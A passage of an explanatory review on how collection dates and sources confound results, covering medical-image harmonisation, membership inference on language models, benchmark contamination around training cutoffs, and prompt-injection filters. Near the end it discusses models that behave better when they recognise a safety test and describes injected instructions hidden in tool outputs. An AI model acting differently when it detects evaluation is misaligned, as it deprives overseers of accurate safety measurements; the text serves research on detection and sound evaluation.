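| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial training + rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Mutual information + rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
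| MMD | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Müller and Berens favour distance correlation with rebalancing, which had the best or joint best score on all three datasets. Mutual information alone did about as well but took much longer to train (501 minutes against 3 for the digits). Distance correlation with rebalancing beat plain rebalancing by a small margin on the first two datasets and a larger one on the retinal scans, but there plain rebalancing's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.09 across five training runs.

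Rebalancing probably helps distance correlation so much because the two training goals otherwise conflict. If the disease and the confounder match 95% of the time, features that predict each of them well can't be independent. But this doesn't explain why mutual information did well without rebalancing.

The poor results for MMD may have a simpler cause. The formula in the paper tests whether the two groups of features have the same distribution, not whether they are independent, so two identical copies of the features would get a perfect score. Müller and Berens suggest that MMD is sensitive to how the features are distributed.

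The methods also differ in how much information about the confounder remains in the network's features, which the AUC does not measure. In the chest X-rays, a simple classifier could correctly identify the patient's sex from the disease features 85% of the time after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation. In the retinal scans, it could still detect the filter 80% of the time after rebalancing alone. A rebalanced network may therefore still encode the confounder while relying on it much less.

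How much the remedies helped depended on the strength of the confounder, which the researchers varied from 70% to 98%. For the digits, the remedies helped little up to 85%, but they raised AUC by about 5–10 points at 95%, and the best methods raised it by 25–30 points at 98%. For the retinal scans, gains appeared at around 90% and reached 40–50 points at 98%. For the chest X-rays, several methods already helped at 70–85%. So the damage from a moderate confounder may vary widely between datasets.

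These results are encouraging for large datasets in which a few images break the confounded pattern, but they are less informative for a collection like the breast thermography data. Müller and Berens drew their training images from sets of about 40,000 to 100,000, where 5% is a lot of pictures, whereas 5% of the clinic's 200 photographs is ten. They also dealt with only one, known confounder, and a network that can't use one shortcut may learn another.

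### Does removing the era discard real information?

People photographed in different eras, or on different scanners, may really differ. If a hospital bought a new scanner when it opened a clinic for severe cases, then which scanner was used is evidence of how severe a patient's case is. A method that removes every trace of the scanner could also remove signs of severity.

Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019), in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, measured differences between sites due to both the equipment and the people scanned. They had brain scans of 805 people from nine Japanese sites, some healthy and some with psychiatric disorders. They also had nine healthy men scanned at 12 sites, including the original nine. Scanning the same men at every site isolated the effect of the equipment, and the researchers could then estimate how much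 of the remaining difference between sites came from the people.

The equipment typically changed the measured connections between brain regions more than schizophrenia, depression or autism did. Differences between the sites' participants had effects not much smaller than those of the disorders. Common harmonisation methods, including ComBat, treat both as one site effect, so they can remove real differences between patients. Yamashita and colleagues corrected only for the equipment effect, reducing it by 29% and improving the signal-to-noise ratio by 40%. This correction was more targeted but still incomplete, and it couldn't solve the problem for autism because all 49 autistic patients came from one site. Any peculiarity of that site's patients remained part of the estimated effect of autism.

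One reply to the objection is that users can tell the correction method which real differences to keep. ComBat, for instance, can preserve the effects of age and sex. But *ComBatLS* points out that methods in this family preserve only the traits that the user names in advance. Users therefore can't tell them to keep a difference they don't know about.

Another reply is that real information is worth keeping only if it will still hold when the model is used. Jabbour and colleagues give the example of older people's higher risk of pneumonia, which holds in most hospitals and can legitimately help a model. Even then, it would be safer to give the model the patient's age than to let it guess from the camera. Removal may also do little harm to performance. On the benchmark's original chest X-ray test, where the researchers had not reversed anything, rebalancing raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.88,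 though MMD lowered it to 0.74.

#### Scanner identity in the ABCD study

It is often hard to tell which kind of information a scanner provides. In *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation*, Rahman, Shuva and colleagues (2026) predicted the cognitive test scores of children aged about ten, using data from 21 US sites of the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study. Their models received brain scans along with facts such as age, family income and the scanner's serial number. The researchers estimated how strongly each of these facts affected the predictions, and the scanner ranked first in all 27 of their summaries.

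A scanner doesn't affect how a child does on a vocabulary test. Its serial number may have helped the models allow for technical differences between the images, which would be harmless or even useful. It may also have served as a proxy for where the children live and go to school. Rahman and colleagues say that their analysis can't separate these explanations. The ranking is also uncertain, because they added up the scores of all the scanners, and a variable with many categories can rank first just because it has more scores to add.

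They suggest testing the models on sites or scanners left out of training. That would show whether the predictions are accurate elsewhere, but if they fail, it probably wouldn't show why, since under either explanation a model has learned nothing about a new scanner's serial number. Scanning some of the same children at several sites would measure the technical part directly.

### Preventing the confound

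The most reliable remedy is to photograph healthy and sick people in every period, in random order. Nygaard and colleagues also recommend a balanced design over any later correction. If the clinic can't recruit both groups at the same rate, even a few healthy volunteers in each later period would fill the empty cell.

Staff should also record the date, device, software version and protocol for every image. Rebalancing, ComBat and the training methods described above all require the era of each image, so poor records can rule out a correction that would otherwise be possible. Publishers who shift dates could still release an equipment code and a broad collection period.

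Whenever a clinic replaces a camera, it should photograph some people with both the old and the new one. The camera's effect can then be estimated and subtracted, even in a completely confounded collection. Suppose the staff in the first redness table photograph 20 volunteers with both cameras and find that the new one adds 3 points. The disease then accounts for the other 2 points of the 5-point difference between healthy and sick people, provided that the camera affects healthy and sick hands alike and that no other difference between the two periods affects the redness measurements.

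Bridgeford and colleagues also favour measuring the same people under every condition, but warn that people can change between sessions. Randomising the order of the conditions helps with this. Yamashita and colleagues measured the same nine travellers under each condition, but healthy men aged 24 to 32 may not show how a scanner affects images of older patients.

*Brain structure characteristics in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder elucidated using traveling-subject harmonization* compared two corrections for scanner differences, using scans of the same 14 people on four scanners. Before correction, 40 of 82 brain regions differed between scanners. None did after either correction, one of which used these scans directly while the other used ComBat. The equal results aren't surprising, because scanning the same people on every scanner gives a perfectly balanced dataset,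 which is where ComBat works best. Using such scans directly should help more when the scanners have different patients.

Laboratories can do the same with a shared sample. In *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies using a reference-material-based ratio method*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used material grown from the cells of two parents and their twin daughters. They arranged the data so that each batch contained samples from only one of three family members, plus reference samples from the fourth. ComBat could not separate the three people in this arrangement, although it could when the batches were balanced. Dividing each measurement by the reference's value from the same batch worked for RNA, proteins and small molecules.

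Some methods that use no reference sample also did well in parts of this test. This may be because each person's samples came from five batches, which shows how much batches differ when the person stays the same. If each class in a collection comes from only one era, the differences between eras can't be measured this way.

Longer follow-up can fix a dataset whose collection ended too early, but waiting can't add a combination of conditions that a finished collection never included. The clinic can add the missing comparison only if it still has the old camera and the camera works.

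## How do dates distort reports of what language models know and can do?

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its *training cutoff*. Researchers often count texts and test questions from before that date as seen by the model and newer ones as unseen, then compare the two. But texts from different years also differ in topic, vocabulary and difficulty, so researchers can mistake the effect of a text's collection period for the effect of the model having seen it.

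### Has the model seen this text?

*Membership inference* means trying to tell whether a given text or image was in a model's training data. People use it to argue that a developer trained on copyrighted books, or that a model was trained on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) before being tested on it.

The methods are called attacks because the idea comes from privacy research. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and most attacks rely on the fact that the actual words of a text tend to get higher probabilities if the text was in the training data. The simplest attack averages over all the words. Min-K% uses only the words with the lowest probabilities. Zlib compares the model's score with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, to account for repetitive text being easy for any model to predict.

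To test an attack, researchers need texts the model has seen (*members*) and texts it hasn't (*non-members*). With a small model, they can split a collection at random and train on one half. Few can afford to do this with a large model, and nobody can do it with one that a company has already released, so researchers usually assemble the two groups afterwards. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its members from Wikipedia event pages written before 2017 and its non-members from event pages written after the start of 2023. It is meant for any model trained between those dates.

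Most of these labels are probably right, but the date separates the two groups as completely as the camera separated healthy and sick people in the original clinic example. A page about an event in 2023 contains many names that weren't in the training data of a model trained in 2022, so the model has trouble predicting the text. If the developer left out a page about an event in 2016, the model would probably still predict it well, because other pages describe the same event. An attack could therefore do well on WikiMIA by distinguishing older events from newer ones.

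Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how well this approach works. A *blind baseline* is a membership test that doesn't use the model. Unlike a metadata-only baseline, it may use the text, but any success must come from a difference between the two groups of texts.

One baseline for WikiMIA classified a text as a member if the latest date it mentioned was before 2023. It identified 52.3% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order, identified 94.7% of the members. The best published attack, which had access to the model's probabilities, identified 43.2%.

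The researchers did the same for seven other test sets. Dates separate members from non-members in six of the eight:

| Members and non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia events before 2017, after 2022 (WikiMIA) | Caught at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books known to GPT-3, books from 2023 or later (BookMIA) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
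| Wikipedia before March 2020, after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Research papers before July 2020, from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| Research papers before March 2023, from March 2023 | Caught at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research papers from February 2023, from March 2023 | Caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The baseline in the fifth row used no classifier and guessed "member" for any paper that cited nothing from 2022 or later. In the last row, the groups are only a month apart, but a word list still did slightly better than the best attack. GPT-4 came out in the middle of March 2023, and a large computer-vision conference had its deadline that month. March papers were about 25 times more likely than February papers to contain "GPT-4" or a term from that conference's paper template. A month can therefore be long enough for an era cue to appear, though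 both methods caught too few papers here to be of much use.

The BookMIA result is weaker than it looks because snippets from one book could appear in both the training and test data of the word classifier. When Das and colleagues kept each author's books on one side of the split, the classifier's AUC fell to 0.803, below the 0.880 of the best attack. The two groups of books clearly differ in wording, but this doesn't fully explain the attack's performance.

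Das and colleagues conclude that evaluations of this kind can't show whether a model leaks its training data. That is a fair judgement of the evaluations, but it doesn't prove that the attacks relied on dates, just as a strong metadata-only baseline doesn't prove that a diagnostic model used the metadata. Some more direct evidence comes from earlier experiments they cite, in which attacks on a family of open models worked better as the gap in time between members and non-members grew.

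### A widespread fault that newer test sets repeated

In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) found at least ten attacks proposed that year alone, most of them tested on data that researchers had gathered after the model's release. Their bag-of-words classifier often beat the attacks on six such datasets, which more than ten papers had used. One of the six came from an earlier paper by Meeus and co-workers.

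The survey recommends four ways out:

- use the random split between training and test data that some open developers publish
- insert random, unique sequences into the training data and test for those
- train an existing model further on a random half of a small dataset
- correct for the difference between the groups statistically, for instance by comparing documents from just before and just after the cutoff

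The first three make membership random, so the date can't predict it. The last keeps the confound and tries to limit the damage.

Some later datasets kept the old design and changed only the dates. WikiMIA-24 has members from before 2017 and non-members from after March 2024. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) reports that a blind baseline reached an AUC of 0.999 on this dataset, compared with 0.998 for the best published attack.

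In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this problem by pairing two versions of the same Wikipedia summaries, one from the end of 2016 and one from 2024 or later, and keeping only pairs of similar length. Members and non-members therefore cover the same topics. The blind baseline of Emelyanov and colleagues dropped to 0.577, while the best attack reached 0.640. This is more encouraging, but all the members are still older than the non-members. An updated summary may mention recent facts that the model predicts poorly, so the gap between 0.577 and 0.640 needn't come from memorisation.

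Hallinan and colleagues also used the original WikiMIA and acknowledged that its dates may distort results. They explained that few other test sets are available because developers of closed models don't disclose their training data. A high score on WikiMIA is still hard to interpret, however.

The same thing happened with images. One popular test set combines 300 photographs used in training with 300 taken from the web after the model was trained. In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.949 using image features alone. They then built a set of 6,000 images in which the training and non-training images came from the same period and similar sources. On this set, image features gave AUCs of 0.515 to 0.583, and the membership inference attacks they tested fell to near chance.

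### What remains when the dates match?

#### Splitting the data at a checkpoint

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets a random split from existing models. Developers shuffle the data before training, and some publish both the shuffled order and *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved along the way. The paper uses a checkpoint from late in the first pass through the data. Members are the texts the model had trained on by then, and non-members are the texts still to come. Because the order is random, the two groups have the same mix of dates, topics and sources, apart from chance differences.

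The researchers first checked the split with blind baselines, which were classifiers trained on 8,000 texts from The Pile, a large public collection. The classifiers' AUCs on 2,000 other texts were between 0.490 and 0.505. The researchers then ran six published attacks on five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The attacks' AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5.

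With 2,000 test texts, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.013, so the experiment would usually fail to detect a true AUC of 0.52. The experiment also covers an especially hard case, because the model had been trained on each member only about once, possibly long before the checkpoint, whereas a famous book or a popular benchmark may occur many times in a training set. Wang and colleagues tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, and they note that another kind of attack, which takes much more compute because it requires training many comparison models, has succeeded elsewhere.

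The method also avoids a flaw in an earlier fix, which started from a random split and then removed non-members that overlapped with the training data. Removing these made the remaining non-members less repetitive than the members, and on some parts of the data a bag-of-words classifier could tell the two groups apart with an AUC of up to 0.86.

#### Matching the texts one group at a time

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMO-DETECT*, matched the groups deliberately instead of relying on chance. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published all the training data. For each of nine kinds of text, such as academic papers, code and maths problems, they proceeded in three steps:

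1. They collected non-members from the same source as the training data and threw out any text in which 20% or more of the 13-word sequences (strictly, sequences of 13 tokens) also occurred in the training data.
2. Where the developers had applied a quality threshold, they took non-members from just below it and members from just above it.
3. A search program then picked the members whose word frequencies, length and, where known, dates best matched those of the non-members.

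The two groups are closely matched. Their academic papers, for example, have average dates only one day apart. A bag-of-words classifier had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52 on every kind of text.

On this test set, the 15 attacks that need no labelled examples had an average AUC of 0.58. The best was Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, which averaged 0.68. The more effective attacks did much better on purpose-written maths problems, where they averaged 0.86, than on everything else, where they averaged 0.59. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the five best attacks reached 0.95 to 1.00 for the newer OLMo 3 models.

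Membership inference can therefore work well on some benchmark questions even when dates and vocabulary match. This is consistent with the results near 0.5 from Wang and colleagues, who tested ordinary training text, because the attacks averaged only 0.55 on the comparable part of OLMo-Detect. Some of the remaining signal could also be an artefact, because the first step removed formulaic passages from the non-members only, and a classifier that looks at single words wouldn't detect a difference in phrases.

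Shi and colleagues also made a *shifted* version to test the effect of poor matching. They kept the same non-members but drew the members at random from the training data, matching only the number and length of the texts. They could do this for seven kinds of text. The AUC of each attack they compared changed significantly on three to six of them, and the largest change for a single attack was 0.42.

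On mathematical web pages, the shift raised the simplest attack's AUC by 0.29 and lowered the Zlib attack's by 0.31, although both attacks start from the same probabilities. Mismatched groups can make an attack look better or worse, so one can't correct an old result by subtracting a fixed amount. The shifted version changes quality and vocabulary along with the dates, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the era.

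#### Looking inside the model

A different approach trains a probe on the model's internal activations to separate a benchmark from a comparison set, in the hope that the activations show some familiarity with the benchmark. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, objects that a probe will use any difference between the two sets, including their dates. Braun's protocol therefore requires that someone who reads only the texts be unable to tell which set each came from. A comparison set written after the cutoff fails this test, so the protocol gives no result for it.

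Few benchmarks have a suitable comparison set. GSM8K does, because other researchers commissioned new problems to match its difficulty and number of solution steps.

Even acceptable sets differ a little in wording, so the protocol subtracts an estimate of how much separation the wording alone would produce. This estimate was the protocol's weak point, because when Braun repeated it with different random splits, it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the chance variation that the significance test allowed for. Including this extra uncertainty raised the P value of the study's one apparently significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Analysts who treat ComBat-corrected data as ordinary data make the same mistake of ignoring uncertainty in the correction.

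Braun reports no contamination in any of the models, but this is not evidence that they were clean, because the protocol also detected none in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions.

### Scores before and after the training cutoff

Many researchers compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff, without trying to determine whether individual texts were in its training data. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) made this easy for programming by collecting problems from three contest websites along with their release dates. If a model does worse on the newer problems, the usual explanation is that it had memorised answers to the older ones.

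But the newer problems may be harder. On questions about the world, a model may also do worse after its cutoff because its knowledge is out of date, even if it memorised no answers. A before-and-after comparison combines all of these effects.

#### Failing the check without having memorised anything

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, ran the comparison where memorisation was impossible. They gave five leading models forecasting questions, such as whether an event would happen by a certain date, that were settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. When they split each model's questions at the middle date, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, which would count as a sign of memorisation under the usual check.

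They attribute this to recency, since a model trained on data up to December has learned a lot about the world in December, which helps more with a question about February than with one about August.

They also prove that no number of additional scores can solve this problem. Let *m* be the model's average error on questions from before the cutoff, *m*₀ the error it would have made without memorised answers, and *L* the error that memorisation saved it. Then

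*m* = *m*₀ − *L*.

Researchers observe only *m*. An observed error of 0.15 could be an error of 0.15 with no memorisation, or an error of 0.25 reduced by 0.10 through memorisation. Testing more questions makes *m* more precise but doesn't separate the two parts, just as photographing more people on the clinic's original schedule doesn't separate the effect of the disease from that of the camera.

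A little memorisation can greatly reduce a model's forecasting error, which is usually measured as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Suppose a model would have given a 40% chance to an event that did happen. Its error would be 0.6² = 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the right answer, to 70%, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

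#### A jump at the cutoff

Zhang and Stadie propose looking for a sudden change in a model's performance at its training cutoff. Ordinary knowledge should fade gradually as questions get further from the training data, but memorised answers stop at the cutoff. To account for changes in question difficulty, they compare the model with others that have different cutoffs. If the questions became harder on a certain date, the other models should do worse from then on too.

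One test compared two copies of the same model. Both were trained on the same news-style documents about the forecasting questions, except that only one copy's documents included the outcomes. That copy showed a jump of 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the other.

On LiveCodeBench, the method gives good evidence of memorisation. Relative to newer models, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.0 percentage points at its cutoff in October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its cutoff in April 2024. Neither model had a significant drop at the other's cutoff, whereas a general rise in problem difficulty would have affected both at the same time.

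The forecasting results are less clear. Zhang and Stadie compared each of four leading models with models from other companies and found no significant jump at any model's own cutoff, but this comparison could miss effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.11. They also compared GPT-5.5, one of the four, with forecasts that its sister models had made before the outcomes were known, and found a jump of 0.078. That comparison included only 60 questions from before the cutoff, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

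#### The same material in different words

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) separated memory from difficulty by changing the wording of questions. They had a language model write 1,643 multi-step problems based on mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on problems from papers published after their cutoffs. The researchers then blanked out words in the abstracts of papers from the same period and asked three of the models to fill them in. These three did slightly worse on abstracts published after their cutoffs.

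| Questions | Models | Change after the cutoff, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems written from physics papers | 8 | +0.4 to +5.9 |
| Blanks in abstracts of papers from the same collection | 3 | −2.3 to −0.7 |
| Blanks in abstracts from an earlier study | 3 others | −5.3 to −3.5 |
| Wikipedia news items, original wording | 3 | −7.6 to −1.0 |
| The same news items, reworded | same 3 | −5.0 to +2.8 |

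The falls in the second row are small, and one of the three models improved slightly on a different measure of accuracy. The LiveCodeBench result is more informative. After a language model rewrote 400 of the problems so that the same program would still solve them, the clear fall in GPT-4 and GPT-4o's scores disappeared.

Zhang and colleagues take this result as a sign that the before-and-after check is fragile. It also helps explain the original fall. If later contests had been harder, the rewritten versions should have been harder too, since they required the same solutions. It seems more likely that the models recognised the old wording. Together with the jumps at each model's own cutoff, this is fairly strong evidence that memorisation inflated the early scores on LiveCodeBench.

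Even without a fall, a model may be contaminated. For 40 papers known to be in the training data of one open model, Zhang and colleagues estimated which training documents most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5% of the time for problems written by a language model. The model had trained on the papers in both cases, but it had little opportunity to use its memory of them on the written problems.

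Questions based on recent papers may also be unexpectedly easier. The researchers suggest that the number of papers has grown so fast that more of the recent ones contain trivial results.

#### Comparisons that can't be interpreted

Some before-and-after comparisons are also confounded by a change of source. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand online discussions, compares Stack Exchange threads from 2008 to 2018 with Hacker News threads from 2026. Models did not do consistently better on the older threads. But if the Stack Exchange discussions were harder, that could have hidden an advantage from memorisation. The paper says that its check can't rule out contamination.

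In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions from after their cutoffs as on earlier ones. This is mildly reassuring for the older models, but only three questions came from after GPT-5.4's cutoff.

An apparent effect of publication date can also reflect differences in how often papers are cited. *AssayBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the results of laboratory experiments on cells. Gemini 3 Pro's performance seemed to depend on the year of publication, but most of that effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for citations. This is consistent with memorisation, because highly cited papers probably occur more often in training data. Highly cited experiments may also tend to have clearer results that are easier to predict.

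#### Does memorisation change which model is best?

One could also hold the questions fixed and compare models released before and after a benchmark. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that this rarely works. In one collection of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, nine benchmarks had no model old enough to be clean, so there was no comparison to make. In a larger collection, the few clean models were much weaker than the rest. For GSM8K, the estimated effect of exposure changed sign depending on how the researchers averaged over the questions.

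They then compared how a model did on each question's original wording and on a paraphrase. A model that has memorised the question should do better on the original, while one that has only the skill should do equally well on both. But paraphrasing can change a question's difficulty. On one benchmark, clean models scored about 21 percentage points lower on the paraphrases, so the researchers subtracted a clean model's gap from the tested model's gap.

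They checked the method on models that other researchers had trained on test questions. After the subtraction, these models had an average gap of 19 points, while models trained only on legitimate practice questions had none. The method did not detect models trained on the paraphrases themselves.

Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on the original questions and again on paraphrases, and the two rankings were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.997. If every model has memorised a benchmark to a similar degree, all the scores rise together and the ranking changes little. The models come from older families such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

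Results for forecasting are very different. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions settled before their cutoffs. The models' ranking on all 208 questions correlated at only 0.532 with their ranking on the 94 clean ones. This may be because the models have different cutoffs, so some could have read the answers to many more questions than others. But part of the gap in accuracy could be due to recency, and with only 94 questions, chance alone would reorder models of similar ability. The two studies therefore don't really conflict, and whether memorisation changes a ranking probably depends on how unequally the models were exposed to the answers.

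### The date in the prompt

The date on which a test is run can affect a language model's score, even if all the questions are old and the model has memorised none of them. Software often adds text to a user's message before the model receives it, and for many open models this text includes the current date. Running the same test on two different days therefore gives the model slightly different prompts.

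Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, measured the date's effect on six models, using four benchmarks of knowledge, maths, instruction following and programming. They set each model to always choose its most likely next word and changed only the date. Repeated runs with the same date gave identical answers, so any change had to come from the date.

Each model answered 96 questions from each benchmark under nine plausible dates, mostly from 2024 to 2026. Across all pairs of dates, the median share of answers that switched between right and wrong was 6.6%. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing how many questions the computer processes at once.

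The overall scores moved much less, by a median of 2.3 percentage points, because the switches largely cancelled out. For example, 6.6% of 96 answers is about six. If four of those go from wrong to right and two from right to wrong, the score rises by two answers, or about 2 points. One model switched 20.5% of its answers on the programming test, but its score moved by 3.5 points.

The date here is an uncontrolled variable rather than a learned shortcut. Every question in a single run comes with the same date, so the model can't use it to work out which answer is right. In the formula from the clinic example, *a* and *b* are equal, so the date alone gives an AUC of 0.5. The date adds noise to a score but doesn't systematically inflate it.

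The noise still matters when two models differ by only a point or two and ran on different days. It matters more for studies of individual questions, such as comparisons of original and paraphrased wording. It could also confound a comparison of old and new questions if someone tested all the old ones on one day and all the new ones on another, although the effect would probably be small.

None of the 11 evaluation tools that Zahran and colleagues examined keeps the date in the prompt constant by default. Of the 16 published papers they checked that had used models of this kind, 13 named the graphics processor, but none gave the date in the prompt. Evaluators can remove the problem by setting one date for every run and reporting it with the score.

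## Do safety classifiers learn the source of a text instead of its content?

Safety classifiers can learn the source of a text, and their scores usually drop on texts from sources that weren't in their training data. It is much harder to establish how much of a particular score comes from the source. These classifiers include filters for malicious prompts, probes meant to show whether a language model recognises a test, and detectors of AI-written text. Researchers often take most examples of one class from one source and most of the other from a different source.

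Each source has its own collection period, but also its own authors, subjects and format. Most of the studies below measure the effect of source or format, so they are only indirect evidence about era. For example, the harmless training examples for some prompt filters include emails that employees of the energy company Enron wrote around 2000. The malicious examples are much newer because they target chatbots. A filter could tell the two apart by their age, but it could equally well use the emails' greetings or signatures.

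### Testing prompt filters on a new dataset

A malicious prompt may ask a model for dangerous help, try to persuade it to break its rules, or hide instructions in a document it has to read. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious, and trained probes on the internal activations of language models to recognise the malicious ones. For testing, it merged two very similar datasets, leaving 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts, five only harmless ones, and six both.

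Based on his counts, a filter that scored each prompt only by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset would have an AUC of about 0.974. The year alone happens to give the same AUC in the breast thermography data.

Fomin then ran a *leave-one-dataset-out* test, which is leave-one-group-out testing with whole datasets as the groups. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, were:

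| Test | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.996 |
| Official test sets of six of the datasets | 0.997 |
| Source alone, from the counts | 0.974 |
| Each dataset left out in turn | 0.912 |

The probe did better than the source alone in ordinary cross-validation, so it had learned something besides the source. But part of what it had learned did not help on a new dataset. Fomin found the same pattern in all four models he tested both ways, with drops of 0.080 to 0.165.

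The size of the drop varied a lot between datasets. For the six with official test sets, he could compare the probe's accuracy with and without other prompts from the same dataset in training (the two columns use different samples of prompts):

| Dataset | Malicious | Same dataset in training | Dataset left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
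| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

In the Enron row, a probe trained on other Enron emails wrongly flagged fewer than one in 100 emails, while one trained without any Enron emails wrongly flagged about 17 in 100.

Recognising the dataset can't explain the Jayavibhav row, because half of that dataset's prompts are malicious. The probe must have relied on some difference between the malicious and benign prompts that doesn't hold in other datasets. The curators may have taken the two groups from different sources, in which case the probe could still have learned source instead of content, or they may have defined "malicious" differently from other curators.

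A good result with one model didn't guarantee a good result with another. One dataset consists of instructions hidden in the output of software tools. When Fomin left it out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the dataset's prompts, and the probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

#### How fair is the test?

The AUC of 0.912 may exaggerate the drop. AUC can't be calculated for a dataset with only one class, so Fomin pooled the predictions of 17 separately trained probes, which can lower the AUC even if each probe ranks its own prompts well. The drops in accuracy may also be partly due to a cut-off of 0.5 that doesn't suit the new dataset.

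In other ways, the test may be too easy. About 10.5% of the prompts have an exact copy in another dataset. All of these are harmless prompts shared between harmless datasets, so a probe may have trained on some of the prompts in the held-out dataset. Training on a similar dataset also raises accuracy. When Fomin left out both datasets of direct harmful requests together instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

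This test also wouldn't reveal an era confound that runs through the whole collection, for instance if every malicious dataset were newer than every harmless one. Fomin didn't compare the datasets' dates with their labels.

### Why the usual remedies didn't close the gap

Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. It used *sparse features*, which represent a model's activations as a very long list of numbers, most of them zero, that are easier to interpret. With the raw activations used to get the AUC of 0.912, it was right 89.1% of the time. The source can therefore usually be identified from the activations, but as with the era of a medical image, this doesn't show that a probe uses it.

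Fomin looked at the 50 sparse features with the most weight in the filter. For 14 of them, the weight fell by more than half or changed sign when he left out one of the datasets, which suggests they were shortcuts. But switching those 14 off changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points. He thinks other features made up for the loss, and he doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

He also removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source. On average, this made the filter 1.75 percentage points worse on datasets it hadn't trained on, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect varied widely between datasets, with a gain of 21 points on one and a loss of 34 on another. The same parts of the activations therefore seem to carry information about both the source and the danger, which would explain why it is hard to remove one and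 keep the other.

Altogether, Fomin tried seven remedies, including adversarial training and reweighting, which researchers have also used on medical images. The remedies changed results on left-out datasets by −1.75 to +0.7 points. He didn't tune them exhaustively, so a better-tuned version of one might still work.

#### Asking the model to classify the prompt

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tried to get more transferable activations by adding a short instruction after the user's message. The instruction told the model to classify the message, and they took the activations at the end of it. A deployed system would then discard the instruction so that it wouldn't affect the answer the user gets.

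The experiment used three open models and held out one dataset at a time. Asking the model for a verdict of "malicious" or "benign" raised the average AUC by 3.8 percentage points on a Llama model and 3.2 on a Gemma model, but only 0.6 on a Qwen model, whose probe had little room to improve. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well, so most of the gain seems to come from the request to classify and not from any mention of harm. Some of it may come from adding any instruction at all, though the requests to classify did better than a neutral instruction to read the message carefully in 38 of 52 comparisons.

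David and Fomin don't claim to have closed the gap or that their probe detects real harmfulness. They rank the malicious prompts of each left-out dataset against one shared set of harmless prompts. This gives an AUC even for datasets with only malicious prompts, but the two classes again come from different sources. The probe can't have learned the left-out source, but it could still benefit from any format or period that the malicious datasets share.

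### Can a probe show that a model recognises a test?

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, safety tests make it look safer than it is. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests *evaluation awareness*. Asking a model whether it is being tested doesn't work well, because the question itself suggests a test, so some researchers look for signs of evaluation awareness in the model's activations.

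#### The evidence from 2025

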